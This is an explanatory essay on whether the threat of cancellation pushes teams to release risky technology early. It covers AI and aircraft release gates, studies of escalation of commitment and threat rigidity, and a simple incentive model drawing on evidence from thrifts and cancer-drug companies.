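# Threatened cancellation and the early release of risky technology

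## The question and the terms it needs

Organisations that build risky technology, such as new aircraft, spacecraft, self-driving cars and large AI models, usually release it in steps and test it between steps. The testing can take years, during which a legislature that funds the project, a parent company, a customer or a regulator may have the power to end it. *Threatened cancellation* means a credible prospect, known to the people on a project, that its funder, owner, customer or government will end it.

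The claim is that people who expect their project to be cancelled will release technology early. They will drop safety steps they would otherwise have kept, such as finishing a test programme, to show a visible result while it might still save the project. Researchers have proposed several reasons why people might act this way. Escalation of commitment is putting more resources into a failing course of action after bad news about it. Threat rigidity is the tendency of people and organisations under threat to use less information, centralise control and fall back on habit. Gambling for resurrection is taking a risk with poor average returns because one's own losses are capped and only a big success would avert failure.

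A team under threat of cancellation might instead become more careful, because an accident could easily end a project that already has opponents. Finding out whether threatened teams more often become more careful or less requires fairly strict definitions of a threat and of a dropped safety step.

### Staged deployment, safety schedules and release gates

*Staged deployment* is the release of a system in steps, to more users or under broader conditions each time, with each step depending on the results of the last. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, describes a typical sequence in which a developer starts with a few outside users under strict monitoring, then extends access to verified commercial customers, accredited researchers and finally the public. A *safety schedule* is the set of tests, reviews and waiting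 periods that a project has set itself before release. A *release gate* is a point in that schedule that a system may pass only if it meets stated conditions.

An early AI example is GPT-2, a language model that the AI lab OpenAI released in four sizes during 2019. The smallest version came out in February, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. The stages differed in the size of the model, not in who could use it. According to OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the gaps were meant to leave time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

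The findings loosely informed OpenAI's decisions. In August it said that it planned to release the full model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change this. By November, Cornell University researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the version before it and 6.07 for the one before that, and OpenAI was more inclined to publish because the last gain was so small. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the lab considered too low to rely on by itself. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, and it released the full model.

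OpenAI had only a soft release gate. The August post named things that might change the plan but no result that would stop it. MIT Technology Review noted that OpenAI began to speak of a "staged release" only in May, after the first step. If the lab had hurried the full model out in September, critics would have had trouble pointing to a broken condition. This problem comes up with many AI releases, because a vaguer schedule makes it harder to show that anyone departed from it.

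Flight testing has firmer gates. Test teams start with the manoeuvres they consider less risky and work towards the riskier ones. Pilots call this the build-up approach. NASA's X-59, a research aircraft meant to fly faster than sound without a loud boom, first flew in October 2025. On its second flight, in March 2026, the pilot saw a warning light and, following procedure, landed nine minutes after take-off. NASA (2026) later traced the warning to an incorrectly installed instrument, which the team fixed before the third flight. Fourteen more flights took the aircraft to 95% of the speed of sound. NASA said the team then stopped in late May to review its progress before flying faster. The X-59 passed the speed of sound on June 5, reaching Mach 1.1 at 43,400 feet. The next big step in NASA's plan was Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet.

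*412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) describes how such gates operate at the US Air Force's 412th Test Wing, which works from the same California base. The test team drafts a safety plan, independent reviewers judge the risk that remains, and a named authority accepts or rejects that risk before the test begins. Any later change to the plan also goes through a safety review. Independent reviewers must have no vested interest in the test's success, which rules out anyone whose finances, professional standing or reputation the test would directly affect. This definition matters for the claim about threatened projects because the threat of cancellation gives almost everyone on a project such an interest.

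AI companies now have similar gates, but the company usually both sets the condition and judges whether it has met it. In early 2026 Anthropic trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before staff could use it widely, the first such review at the company. Anthropic then limited outside access to a few partners working on cyber defence, although its written safety policy did not require this. Broader access was to depend on good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and on June 9 the company released a public version, Fable 5, which sends risky requests to a weaker model.

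The 24-hour review also shows that "release" can begin before a model is public. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that AI companies first use their most advanced models internally, for weeks or months. Mythos Preview was in internal use for at least six weeks before its announcement. A company that skipped the internal review would therefore have removed a check on release even if it kept to the public schedule.

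### Four kinds of threat

It matters who has the power to cancel a project, because an early release will impress some decision-makers more than others.

- **A funder cuts the budget.** Funders tend to decide on a calendar, so the temptation is to have something to show before the next vote or funding round.
- **An owner closes a unit.** The owner is comparing the unit with other uses of the same money. A striking demonstration may count for more than a reliable product.
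- **A customer ends a contract.** Here the project must deliver what the contract describes. Sometimes that includes the tests, in which case skipping them is itself a reason to cancel.
- **A government orders withdrawal.** The order will often rest on safety or security grounds, and then haste is a strange way to answer it.

Anthropic faced the last kind in June 2026. Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access to that model and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both for everyone, Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The restrictions ended by July 1, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Both models were already out when the order came, so it cannot explain any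 safety step that Anthropic took or skipped before releasing them. It could only affect the terms of their return and the schedule for later models. The claim about early release is probably weakest for withdrawal orders. A government can also be a funder or a customer, though, and its threats in those roles work differently.

Two other pressures are distinct from all four. *Competitive pressure* is the prospect of losing ground to a rival, without a threat to the project's existence. OpenAI faced some of it in 2019, when other groups released larger language models between August and November, but it kept to its staged release plan. An ordinary deadline is weaker still, because a team that misses it may lose money or reputation but carries on. Nearly every project has rivals and deadlines, and both can reduce testing, so counting them as threats would make the claim true of almost every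 project and explain very little.

Threatened cancellation can overlap with competition and deadline pressure. A rival's success may persuade an owner to close the unit that fell behind, or a funder may announce that it will end the project if it misses another deadline. Both count as threatened cancellation if the people on the project knew of the threat, so the classification depends on what they believed would happen to the project if they waited.

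### From threat to harm

The claim describes a chain of events. Someone threatens to cancel the project, the people who decide about release perceive the threat, they change the safety schedule, they release the system earlier or with less testing than planned, and harm follows. The chain can break at any point. Managers may keep the threat from the engineers or think it is a bluff. They may respond by cutting features or asking for more time, without changing the tests. They may shorten a test and then delay the release for an unrelated reason.

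The claim requires that people dropped a safety step because of a threat of cancellation and then released the technology. It can hold even if no harm follows, though harm affects how much the release matters. Suppose that one system in twenty has a dangerous fault that a certain test would find. Teams that skip the test take the same risk each time, but nineteen times out of twenty they will release a sound system and nobody outside will notice the risk.

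The X-59's nine-minute flight also shows why a gate should be judged by what was known at the time. Landing early was the right decision given what the pilot could see, even though nothing turned out to be wrong with the aircraft and the landing gained only some data. Judging the gate by the outcome would count that landing as a mistake and a lucky shortcut as good management.

### The selection problem

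Most of the detailed evidence about decisions inside troubled projects comes from inquiries, which authorities usually open after an accident. They have no reason to subpoena emails from a threatened project that kept its gates and released a safe system, or from one that its owner quietly closed during testing.

An invented example shows how badly this can mislead. Of 100 threatened projects, 20 drop a release gate and 80 keep all of theirs. Five of the 20 have a serious accident, as do two of the 80. Investigators who study only those seven projects find a dropped gate in five of them, about 71%, when the true share among threatened projects is 20%. Even the 20% is not enough to show the effect of threats, because it has to be compared with the share of *unthreatened* projects that drop gates. If that is also 20%, the threats made no difference.

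The missing records also hide projects that dropped a gate without having an accident. In the example there were fifteen, and inquiries would never find them. Accident reports can therefore exaggerate how often threatened projects drop gates, while still missing most of the cases. They are good evidence that the chain can occur and of how it works inside a project, but poor evidence of how often it occurs.

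Records of restraint often come from the organisation that showed it and wants credit for it, which makes them weaker evidence. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some AI researchers called it a sensible precaution, while others, as MIT Technology Review reported, dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The account of Anthropic's 24-hour review also comes from Anthropic. Such accounts still count as evidence, but an outside audit or a document written for some other purpose deserves more weight.

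### Five questions for each case

Because the record is so uneven, a case is more useful if we ask the same questions about it whether it ended in an accident, a success or a cancellation.

1. *Who threatened what?* There should be a particular party with the power to end a particular project. A general mood of worry about the budget is too little.
2. *Did the people deciding know?* An executive may be in talks with the owner that the engineers who sign off the tests never hear about. Dates matter here, since a threat that arrived after the decision cannot have caused it.
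3. *What safety step did they change?* This needs the schedule as it stood before the threat. A test that outsiders think the project should have had is a different complaint from a test that the project planned and then cut.
4. *Does a document or a witness link the change to the threat?* Timing alone is weak evidence, because a troubled project is forever changing its plans. Minutes or messages from the time are better than memories collected after an accident, when everyone has a reason to blame pressure from above.
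5. *What else could explain it?*

An early release often has a plausible explanation other than threatened cancellation, such as competitive pressure or an ordinary deadline. A system can also get out early without anyone deciding to release it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the model's weights, the files needed to run it independently, leaked twelve days later.

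A team may also change the order of its tests because it has learned something. *Deconstructing Myths about the Build-up Approach* (Jespersen, 2021), written by an instructor at a test pilot school, argues that test teams should revise the order of their tests as they go. The usual rule is to fly slowly first and fast later, but the T-38C, a jet trainer, is prone to engine flameouts at high altitude and low speed, so starting with the faster test points can be safer. On paper, this looks like skipping ahead. Telling it from a shortcut requires knowing why the team changed the order and whether anyone without a stake in the result agreed.

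## What studies of escalation and threat rigidity found

Accident inquiries cannot show how often threatened teams drop safety steps, so this section covers research that did not begin with an accident. Psychologists have run experiments on escalation of commitment since the 1970s, and other researchers have surveyed people who watched real projects go wrong. Research on threat rigidity began with a review of older studies of stress, group behaviour and organisations in crisis.

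### Staw's investment experiment

Much of the research on escalation goes back to *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), an experiment by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw. About 240 business students played a senior executive at a company with falling earnings. The board had found an extra $10 million for research and development, and all of it had to go to one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Roughly half the students read ten years of sales and earnings figures and picked a division. The rest read that someone else had already picked one.

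The story then moved forward five years. Some students learned that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other's losses had grown, and the rest learned the opposite. Everyone had another $20 million to divide between the two divisions as they liked.

Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek report in *Escalation Bias* (1993) that, after bad news, the 119 students who had made the first choice themselves put 64.8% of the new money, about $13 million, back into the division they had picked. After good news they put in only 46.0%, about $9.2 million. The tendency was weaker among students who had inherited the first decision. Staw's explanation, called self-justification, is that people who feel responsible for a bad result spend more on it to prove to themselves and others that they chose well.

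Armstrong and colleagues noticed that the case materials did not give enough information to work out which division would earn more from the next $20 million, so a student could reasonably argue for either. The experiment therefore showed that responsible people decided differently, but not that they made a mistake. Similarly, a team on a real project that asks for more money after a failed test may be wasting it, or may have found a fault it can fix.

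### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Armstrong and colleagues got the original materials from Staw and changed the subject from research to advertising or product design. All 365 students made the first choice themselves, because Staw had found the strongest effect among people who did. Some students saw five years of results, and others saw the same figures labelled as five quarters, to check whether the time people allowed for an investment to work affected their decision. The table gives the share of the $20 million that students put back into their first choice, with Staw's result at the top.

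| Experiment | After bad news | After good news |
|---|---|---|
| Staw, research and development | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, five years, MBA students | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, five years, undergraduates | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, five quarters, undergraduates | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, five years, New Zealand undergraduates | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Advertising, five quarters, New Zealand undergraduates | 58.1% | 54.2% |
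| Product design, five years, New Zealand undergraduates | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, five quarters, New Zealand undergraduates | 47.5% | 56.3% |

Students favoured a failing division in only two of the seven new comparisons, and neither difference was statistically significant. On average, they reinvested 54.1% after bad news and 55.2% after good news. Each group had only 11 to 41 students, so the comparisons could easily have missed a modest effect, but they would have been unlikely to miss one as large as Staw's all seven times. In an earlier replication, Singer and Singer gave Staw's task to 96 people who were responsible for the first investment and then received bad news. Their average reinvestment was also low, at 46%.

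Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's original wording into Polish. They recruited 425 people and kept the 365 who neither rushed the survey nor took more than 50 minutes. Personal responsibility made no detectable difference (p = 0.83), and neither did the combination of responsibility and bad news (p = 0.70). People gave more money to the division that was doing better. The researchers left out a step in which Staw's responsible students briefly explained their choice in writing, because they thought it would confuse the result. But writing a justification may help commit people to a decision, and project managers do it routinely in proposals and budget requests.

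Other recent results are slightly more favourable to Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021) used the standard methods of experimental economics in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had been responsible for the investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, reports partial support for Staw's findings on responsibility. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's replication database lists a 2022 attempt by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. Personal responsibility probably makes some people spend more on a failing project, but less reliably than Staw's results suggest.

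The evidence about earlier spending is stronger. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), a meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues of more than 160 studies, found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already put more money or time into a project. This is the sunk cost effect, in which money that can't be recovered still influences the next decision. Pooling many studies reduces the influence of chance results in any one of them, but it cannot fully correct for unpublished experiments that found no effect.

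Even the sunk cost effect has had mixed results in the laboratory. Białek and colleagues cite work by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, who found the usual effect when people read hypothetical stories but the reverse when the same people did a behavioural task. They also cite a successful replication from 2021. Much of this research relies on students' answers about fictional companies, so it is a weak guide to how an engineer with ten years in a programme will behave.

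An experiment by Fox and Staw, *The Trapped Administrator* (1979), comes closest to the situation of a threatened project. Administrators whose jobs were insecure and whose policy met resistance stuck to that policy more than others did. However, the threat was to the administrator's job, and people may behave differently when their project is at risk but their job is safe. A manager who expects another post after a cancellation has much less reason to fight for the project.

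### How often software projects escalate

Escalation is easier to find outside the laboratory. Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, surveyed American auditors who check companies' information systems. They chose auditors because managers would be reluctant to discuss their own failures and might give biased accounts. Of the 2,231 auditors who received a questionnaire, 579 replied.

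To estimate how often projects escalate, the researchers used the 361 auditors with at least three years' experience and five projects. They defined an escalation as a troubled project that kept receiving resources although the auditor thought it should have been stopped or redirected. The auditors counted an average of 1.92 of their last five projects as escalations, or 38%. The figure over their careers was 30%, and they guessed 38% for all information systems projects. Among the escalated projects that auditors described in detail, escalation lasted 21 months on average, and in one case 21 years.

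One example in the paper is California's child support computer system. The state gave Lockheed Martin a $75.5 million contract in 1992 and expected the system by September 1995. The project went over budget and political disputes followed, but the state's technology department carried on as if nothing were wrong. In April 1997, a state assembly committee asked in a report how bad a project had to get before the department would consider ending it. California's chief information officer cancelled the project that November, after direct spending of $100 million. Estimates of the final cost reached $345 million.

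Escalated projects turned out much worse than the comparison group. Auditors judged 23% of them completed and successful, against 84% of the others. They said that more than 82% had gone over budget, against 48%, and that the average overrun was 156%, against 18%. But the researchers had asked the comparison auditors to choose a completed project that ran so smoothly that they never thought anyone should stop it, so those projects were bound to look better. The survey is more useful for estimating how common escalation is than how much damage it does, and even the estimate of frequency depends on auditors being right about which projects should have ended.

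Keil and colleagues also compared four explanations of escalation, one of which was self-justification. The second was prospect theory, which holds that people take more risks when every option looks like a loss. The researchers tested it by asking whether the main decision-maker had pointed to money already spent. The third, agency theory, is based on the fact that managers know more about a project than their superiors do and may have different interests. The fourth, approach-avoidance theory, treats escalation as a conflict between reasons to continue and reasons to stop. One reason to continue is the *completion effect*, in which a goal attracts people more strongly as they get near it.

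Measures from all four theories helped separate escalated projects from smooth ones. The completion effect did best, correctly classifying over 70% of both groups. The researchers measured it by asking whether the decision-maker had argued that the project had come too far to quit or was too close to the end to stop. But people say such things when someone has suggested quitting, which would rarely happen on a project that nobody wanted to stop. Some of the completion effect's success probably comes from this difference between the groups.

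Being nearly finished still deserves attention, because the last tests before release come when the pull to finish should be strongest. Teams can also easily misjudge how near the end is. Software teams tend to report steady progress up to about 90% and then stay there, sometimes for half of the project's life. A funder who hears "90% complete" two years in a row may reasonably lose patience, and the team may then see the remaining tests as the only obstacle to its survival. That the team would see the tests this way is a guess, since these studies measured whether projects continued and did not look at their tests.

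### The threat-rigidity thesis

Escalation research covers what people do after bad news about a project. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed a more general theory of how threats affect people and organisations. Threatened cancellation fits the description of a threat in Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied this theory to a company that was cutting staff. They describe a threat as an external event or circumstance from which people expect harm to their vital interests.

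Staw, Sandelands and Dutton reviewed earlier research, without running a new experiment, and argued that using less information and centralising control both push people towards the response they have practised most. They applied this argument to individuals, groups and organisations.

Experiments on stress, mostly from the 1940s and 1950s, found that individuals under threat pay attention to fewer things and fall back on well-learned behaviour. A test engineer in this state might closely watch the measurement that worried the funder last month and overlook an odd reading elsewhere.

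The evidence on groups came from studies of cohesion and conformity. When a group blames an outside threat and thinks it can win, its members tend to unite behind the leader, press each other to agree, and play down unwelcome views. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the paper on a website about speaking up at work, notes that these changes can feel like virtues at the time. Members then commonly stay silent without being ordered to.

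Studies of crises and cutbacks found that when an organisation is under threat, information travels through fewer channels and decisions move up the hierarchy. On a threatened project, this could shift the release decision from the engineers who know the test results to executives who are negotiating with the funder.

According to the group-level argument, the effects reverse when members blame the group's own failings or do not expect to win, a point that Psych Safety describes as usually forgotten. Cohesion falls, the leader's position weakens and members dissent openly. So we would expect a project team to become quieter if it thinks a hostile legislature wants to kill a sound design and believes a good demonstration could save the project, but to argue more if it blames its own design. If that is right, we can infer little from the size of the threat unless we also know whom the team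 blames and whether it still has hope.

According to the original paper on threat rigidity, a familiar response that worked before may be what an organisation needs when conditions change gradually. Rigidity becomes dangerous when conditions change so much that the old response no longer works. The studies reviewed in the paper used overlapping but different ideas of threat and control, which made its conclusions more speculative. The parallel between a stressed person and a stressed organisation is attractive, but it needed separate testing.

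More than forty years later, much of that testing remains to be done. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review in the *Journal of Management*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) found that researchers have used the theory widely but have not kept to its assumptions and core arguments. The theory has developed little. They call for work on which threats produce rigid responses, in what circumstances, and how the effects play out over time and across levels. It is still rather unclear how the theory applies to threatened projects, since a budget vote next month and a slow loss of confidence over three years might have quite different effects.

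Some newer evidence from companies supports the basic claim. In *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, Asija and Ringov used a quasi-natural experiment, in which outside events expose some firms to a threat and leave others as a comparison. They found that the threat of losing knowledge could make firms' research and development more rigid, though firms could stay adaptable in some conditions. This method usually gives better evidence of cause and effect than a survey does. However, a firm's fear of losing knowledge differs from a team's fear of losing its project, and more rigid research is not necessarily less safe.

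### Why neither theory predicts an early release

Staw's experiment and its replications measured how much money participants allocated. Participants could not cancel a test or bring forward a launch. Escalation keeps a project going, which could just as well mean paying for another year of tests. California's escalation extended its child support project more than two years beyond the planned finish, which did not rush the project, though it did not save it.

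In the escalation experiments, the person who feels responsible for the project also controls its money. On a threatened project, a legislature or parent company controls the money and is thinking of stopping. If that funder escalates its commitment, the threat goes away. The team may be as committed as ever, but it has to persuade the funder to continue. It could try an early demonstration, offer a cheaper design, find a new partner or ask for a delay. Escalation research helps explain why the team wants to continue, but is little help in predicting which of these options it will choose.

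Threat rigidity alone also can't predict whether a threatened team will release early, because people under threat fall back on habit and habits differ. A rigid team at the US Air Force's 412th Test Wing, where independent safety reviews are routine, might follow the checklist even more closely. At a software company that usually releases products first and fixes them later, the same tendency would push towards an early release. We would need to know what the team did before the threat, especially when it was short of time.

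A rigid team could also miss the danger without dropping any safety tests, so counting dropped tests would not reveal the problem. Its engineers might run every planned test but pay less attention to results they did not expect. Or they might keep running planned tests that no longer suit the system, when a more flexible team would have replaced them.

George and colleagues (2006) combined threat rigidity with prospect theory to predict how organisations respond to threats to their legitimacy. The two theories can lead to opposite predictions, because under threat rigidity people stick to what they know, while under prospect theory people who face a loss become more willing to gamble. Even a team that is willing to gamble still has to get an unsafe system past a release gate built to stop it.

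### Filtered reporting

A release gate works only if the person who decides hears about the problems. If people hide, soften or ignore bad news, a manager can approve a risky release without knowing it is risky. This *filtered reporting* is a plausible way for a threat of cancellation to lead to an early release.

Keil and colleagues describe two forms of it. In the *mum effect*, people hide bad news from their superiors. In the *deaf effect*, superiors receive the news but ignore it or give it too little weight. The researchers count a project as escalated in both cases, because they require only that someone in the organisation had the bad news. Some of the projects they counted may therefore have continued because the person in charge did not know about the problems.

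Agency theory offers a reason for the mum effect. A superior often cannot tell whether bad luck or poor work caused a problem, so a manager who reports a problem risks being blamed either way. In a 1993 experiment by Harrison and Harrell, people were more likely to continue a doubtful project when they believed that they alone knew its prospects and that stopping it would hurt their reputation and career. Keil and colleagues cite later studies with similar results.

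The auditors' survey provides some evidence from real workplaces. Respondents were asked whether the main decision-maker worked in a place where "bad news gets you killed", and whether that person had hidden bad news from top management, distorted it or put a positive spin on it. The correlation between the fear of bad news and the combined measure of concealment was 0.59, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Concealment had a weaker correlation, 0.35, with whether a failed project would damage the person's chances of promotion. The immediate reaction to bad news may matter more than its long-term effect on a career.

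The exact figures deserve little weight. The same auditor answered all the questions, so a low opinion of a manager could have affected every answer. The correlations also seem to include smooth projects, where there was little bad news to hide or fear. Combining these with troubled projects would produce some correlation by itself.

Even mild filtering of warnings can add up in a large organisation. If a warning has to pass through four layers of management and each passes it on 80% of the time, it will reach the top 41% of the time. If a threat to the project lowers the figure to 60% per layer, it will get through only 13% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that each manager decides independently and that the engineer who raised the warning has no other way to reach the top. But a release decision could get much worse in this way without any single manager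 behaving very differently.

The studies of withheld bad news mostly concern late, expensive or disappointing projects. Staff may be more willing to speak up about a danger to someone's life, and in some professions they have a duty to do so. But people eventually notice a missed deadline, while a fault that might appear in one flight out of twenty can go unreported for a long time. An engineer who is unsure about such a fault can also leave it out of a report without lying.

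*Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009), a paper on emergency response, suggests that crew resource management can reduce rigidity. This training teaches aircrews to share information and question each other, including the captain. If people under threat do what they have practised most, a team that has practised raising problems may keep raising them.

A threat of cancellation can also make bad news harder to hide, because it often brings in outsiders. In California, the assembly committee publicly asked the question that the technology department had avoided. Auditors and legislators who already doubt a project will look for problems, and their careers don't depend on it. Whether a threatened team's warnings reach the person who approves the release may depend on whether these outsiders see the test results or only the demonstration.

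## Why a project close to termination may gain from taking risks

Even when nobody filters the bad news, a team may release early because waiting would probably end the project and other people would bear most of the harm from an accident. This is "gambling for resurrection", an idea from research on failing banks, where it is easier to see who gains and who loses.

### Insolvent savings institutions

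US savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money as home mortgages, often for decades at a fixed rate. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned, and many soon became insolvent, owing more than their assets were worth. Most depositors stayed because the government insured their money. According to the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits, thrifts had their own regulator and insurance fund until 1989. The regulator let many insolvent thrifts stay open in the hope that they would recover.

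Suppose a thrift owes its depositors $100 million and has assets worth $95 million. If the owners take no risks, they end up with nothing and the deposit insurer pays $5 million. They could instead lend to a property developer, with a 25% chance of gaining $30 million and a 75% chance of losing $20 million. The loan loses $7.5 million on average, so the owners of a healthy thrift would refuse it. But the owners of this thrift keep $25 million if the loan succeeds and still end up with nothing if it fails. Their average gain is $6.25 million, while the insurer's average loss rises from $5 million to $18.75 million.

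Many thrifts made loans like this. A textbook chapter, *The Savings and Loan Regulatory Debacle*, describes managers who borrowed at high rates to fund very risky loans. A few were lucky, but the chapter's typical thrift ended up with $240 million in assets and $300 million in debts. The Minneapolis Fed's *The S&L Crisis* blames the insurance rules more than the managers, most of whom it considers ordinary people who took a chance when the government had tilted the odds in their favour. Similarly, a project team doesn't need to be unusually reckless to gamble.

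Banking researchers disagree about how common such gambles are. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) notes that most of the banking literature accepts that distressed banks gamble, but it found that distressed US banks in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014 reduced both their debt and their observable measures of risk. *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?* (2020), by the same researchers, lists factors that can offset the incentive to gamble, including regulation, managers' own interests and the value of a bank's charter, which the owners lose if the bank fails. Because the findings are averages, a minority of banks could still have gambled heavily. And if regulators forced some of the caution, the incentive to gamble may still have existed.

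### A model of the release decision

The same reasoning applies to a project whose safety tests are unfinished. Success is worth V to the team, counting pay, careers and pride in the work. If the funder cancels the project or an accident ends it, the team gets 0. Finishing the tests removes the risk of an accident, but there is a probability q that the funder will cancel first. Releasing now saves the project from cancellation but brings a probability p of an accident, which does harm H to other people. On average, the team gets:

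- (1 − p) × V if it releases now
- (1 − q) × V if it waits

The team does better by releasing whenever p is less than q. The size of V doesn't affect this choice, because both options offer a chance at the same prize. Nor does H, since other people bear it.

Suppose V is 100, q is 0.6, p is 0.2 and H is 500. The team gains 80 on average by releasing and 40 by waiting. But releasing also has a 20% chance of causing 500 in harm to other people, an average loss of 100, so the average net value to everyone combined is −20. The table shows how the comparison changes with the team's circumstances.

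| Situation | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Team's own result, 60% chance of cancellation | 80 | 40 |
| The same, counting harm to others | −20 | 40 |
| Team's own result, 10% chance of cancellation | 80 | 90 |
| 60% chance of cancellation, team bears 200 of the harm | 40 | 40 |
| 60% chance of cancellation, team gets 67 if cancelled | 80 | 80 |

At a 10% chance of cancellation, the team waits, even though the accident risk and the harm are unchanged. If the chance of cancellation stays at 60%, the team stops gaining from an early release once it would bear 200 of the harm or receive about 67 on cancellation. In general, the team waits if its share of the harm is at least V(q − p)/p or its payment on cancellation is at least V(q − p)/q. Half of each is also enough, because bearing 100 of the harm lowers the value of releasing by 20, and a payment of about 33 raises the value of waiting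 by 20.

With these numbers, and if nobody outside the team benefits from the project, an early release is better for society as a whole only when the accident risk is below 10%. Between 10% and 60%, the team gains from releasing early but society as a whole loses.

Making the team bear more of the harm is hard because the amount needed, 200, is twice what success is worth to the team, and a company about to close may be unable to pay it. Prosecution, a ruined career and guilt could all count towards that amount. The payment on cancellation need not be cash either, since a good job on another project could be worth 67 to an engineer whose main worry is being out of work.

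There is some evidence from company law that decision-makers take fewer risks when they have to consider other people's losses. In 1991, a Delaware court ruled that directors of a company near insolvency owed duties to its creditors as well as to its shareholders. Becker and Strömberg found in *Fiduciary Duties and Equity-Debtholder Conflicts* (2012) that companies became less risky and invested more after the ruling, but only if they were relatively close to default. The model would predict this, since shareholders of a healthy company bear most of its losses themselves.

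### What the model leaves out

The least realistic assumption is that an early release always saves the project unless there is an accident. Funders may be unimpressed, or may have already decided. Suppose the release only lowers the chance of cancellation from 60% to 50%. The team's chance of avoiding both an accident and cancellation is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, the same as if it had waited. So the temptation to release early should be much stronger when a funder has said that one successful demonstration would save the project.

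The team also has to estimate p and q. If engineers think there is a 20% chance of an accident but the manager hears 5%, the manager may release even when the threat of cancellation is fairly mild. Real tests can't remove all risk, and they may reveal a fault that nobody can fix. A team that thinks only of its own interests has even less reason to finish testing if it suspects such a fault.

Treating the team as one person hides disagreements within it. The engineer who signs off the tests may face prosecution after an accident, while the executive who wants the release has a bonus at stake, so they would put different numbers into the model. The model also leaves out the team's other options, such as asking for a delay, although people under pressure may overlook some of these because of threat rigidity.

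### Cancer drugs at small companies

Drug companies offer one of the better tests of whether people with a single project are slower to give it up. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies put into clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Phase I trials usually involve fewer than 30 patients and mainly test safety. Phase II trials involve up to a few hundred and also test whether the drug works. Phase III trials can involve thousands. After each phase, the company decides whether to pay for the next.

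The study compared mature companies, which had drugs on the market and others in development, with early-stage companies, which had revenue below $30 million and often only one drug in trials. If a mature company drops a drug, its managers can move to another drug. An early-stage company that drops a drug may have to close, or start again in an area where its managers' knowledge is worth less.

The early-stage companies moved 61.4% of their drugs into Phase II within two years, against 45.3% for the mature companies. But in Phase II trials, tumours shrank in an average of about 6% of the early-stage companies' patients, against 12% of the mature companies'. Cash made a large difference, as the table shows.

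| | Mature companies | Early-stage, under $30 million in cash | Early-stage, more cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 50.9% | 75.6% |
| Of those, moved to Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 25.0% | 3.2% |

The last figure represents one drug out of 31. Guedj and Scharfstein found little evidence that larger potential returns justified the small companies' pursuit of drugs that were less likely to succeed. The two groups' drugs were about equally novel, and controlling for novelty and market size barely changed the gap in Phase II decisions. The seven drugs that early-stage companies brought to market earned an average of $12.7 million in their first year, compared with $99.7 million for the mature companies' drugs.

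Guedj and Scharfstein explain this behaviour by proposing that managers weigh a private benefit from keeping the drug alive as well as its value to shareholders. In the release model, a manager at a mature company is like a team that receives a good payment on cancellation. Guedj and Scharfstein accept that over-optimism could produce the same behaviour, so we can't tell from the results whether managers knew they were backing weak drugs.

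Early-stage companies with little cash were only slightly more likely than mature companies to move on to Phase II, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that people rush because they fear running out of money. Guedj and Scharfstein had predicted the small difference, because a company that can't pay for a trial has to persuade investors to fund it, and investors may refuse if the drug is poor. Outside funders seem to restrain a project when they can judge the evidence, but they would restrain it much less if they saw only a demonstration.

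These companies had carried out the Phase I trials and still needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, to sell a drug, so they were not skipping safety steps. The study is good evidence that people with only one project are reluctant to end it, but it provides little evidence about whether they would skip a test to save it.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

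The FDA has also faced time pressure. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund its reviewers, and in return the agency has to decide most applications within a set time. The limit was six months for priority drugs and twelve months, later cut to ten, for others. If the FDA missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in staff funding. It would notice that loss quickly, while the harm from a hasty approval would fall on patients and might take years to appear.

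This resembles the release model, but the FDA faced an ordinary deadline with a large financial penalty, not a threat of closure. The deadline's effect on its decisions is therefore at most indirect evidence about threatened cancellation.

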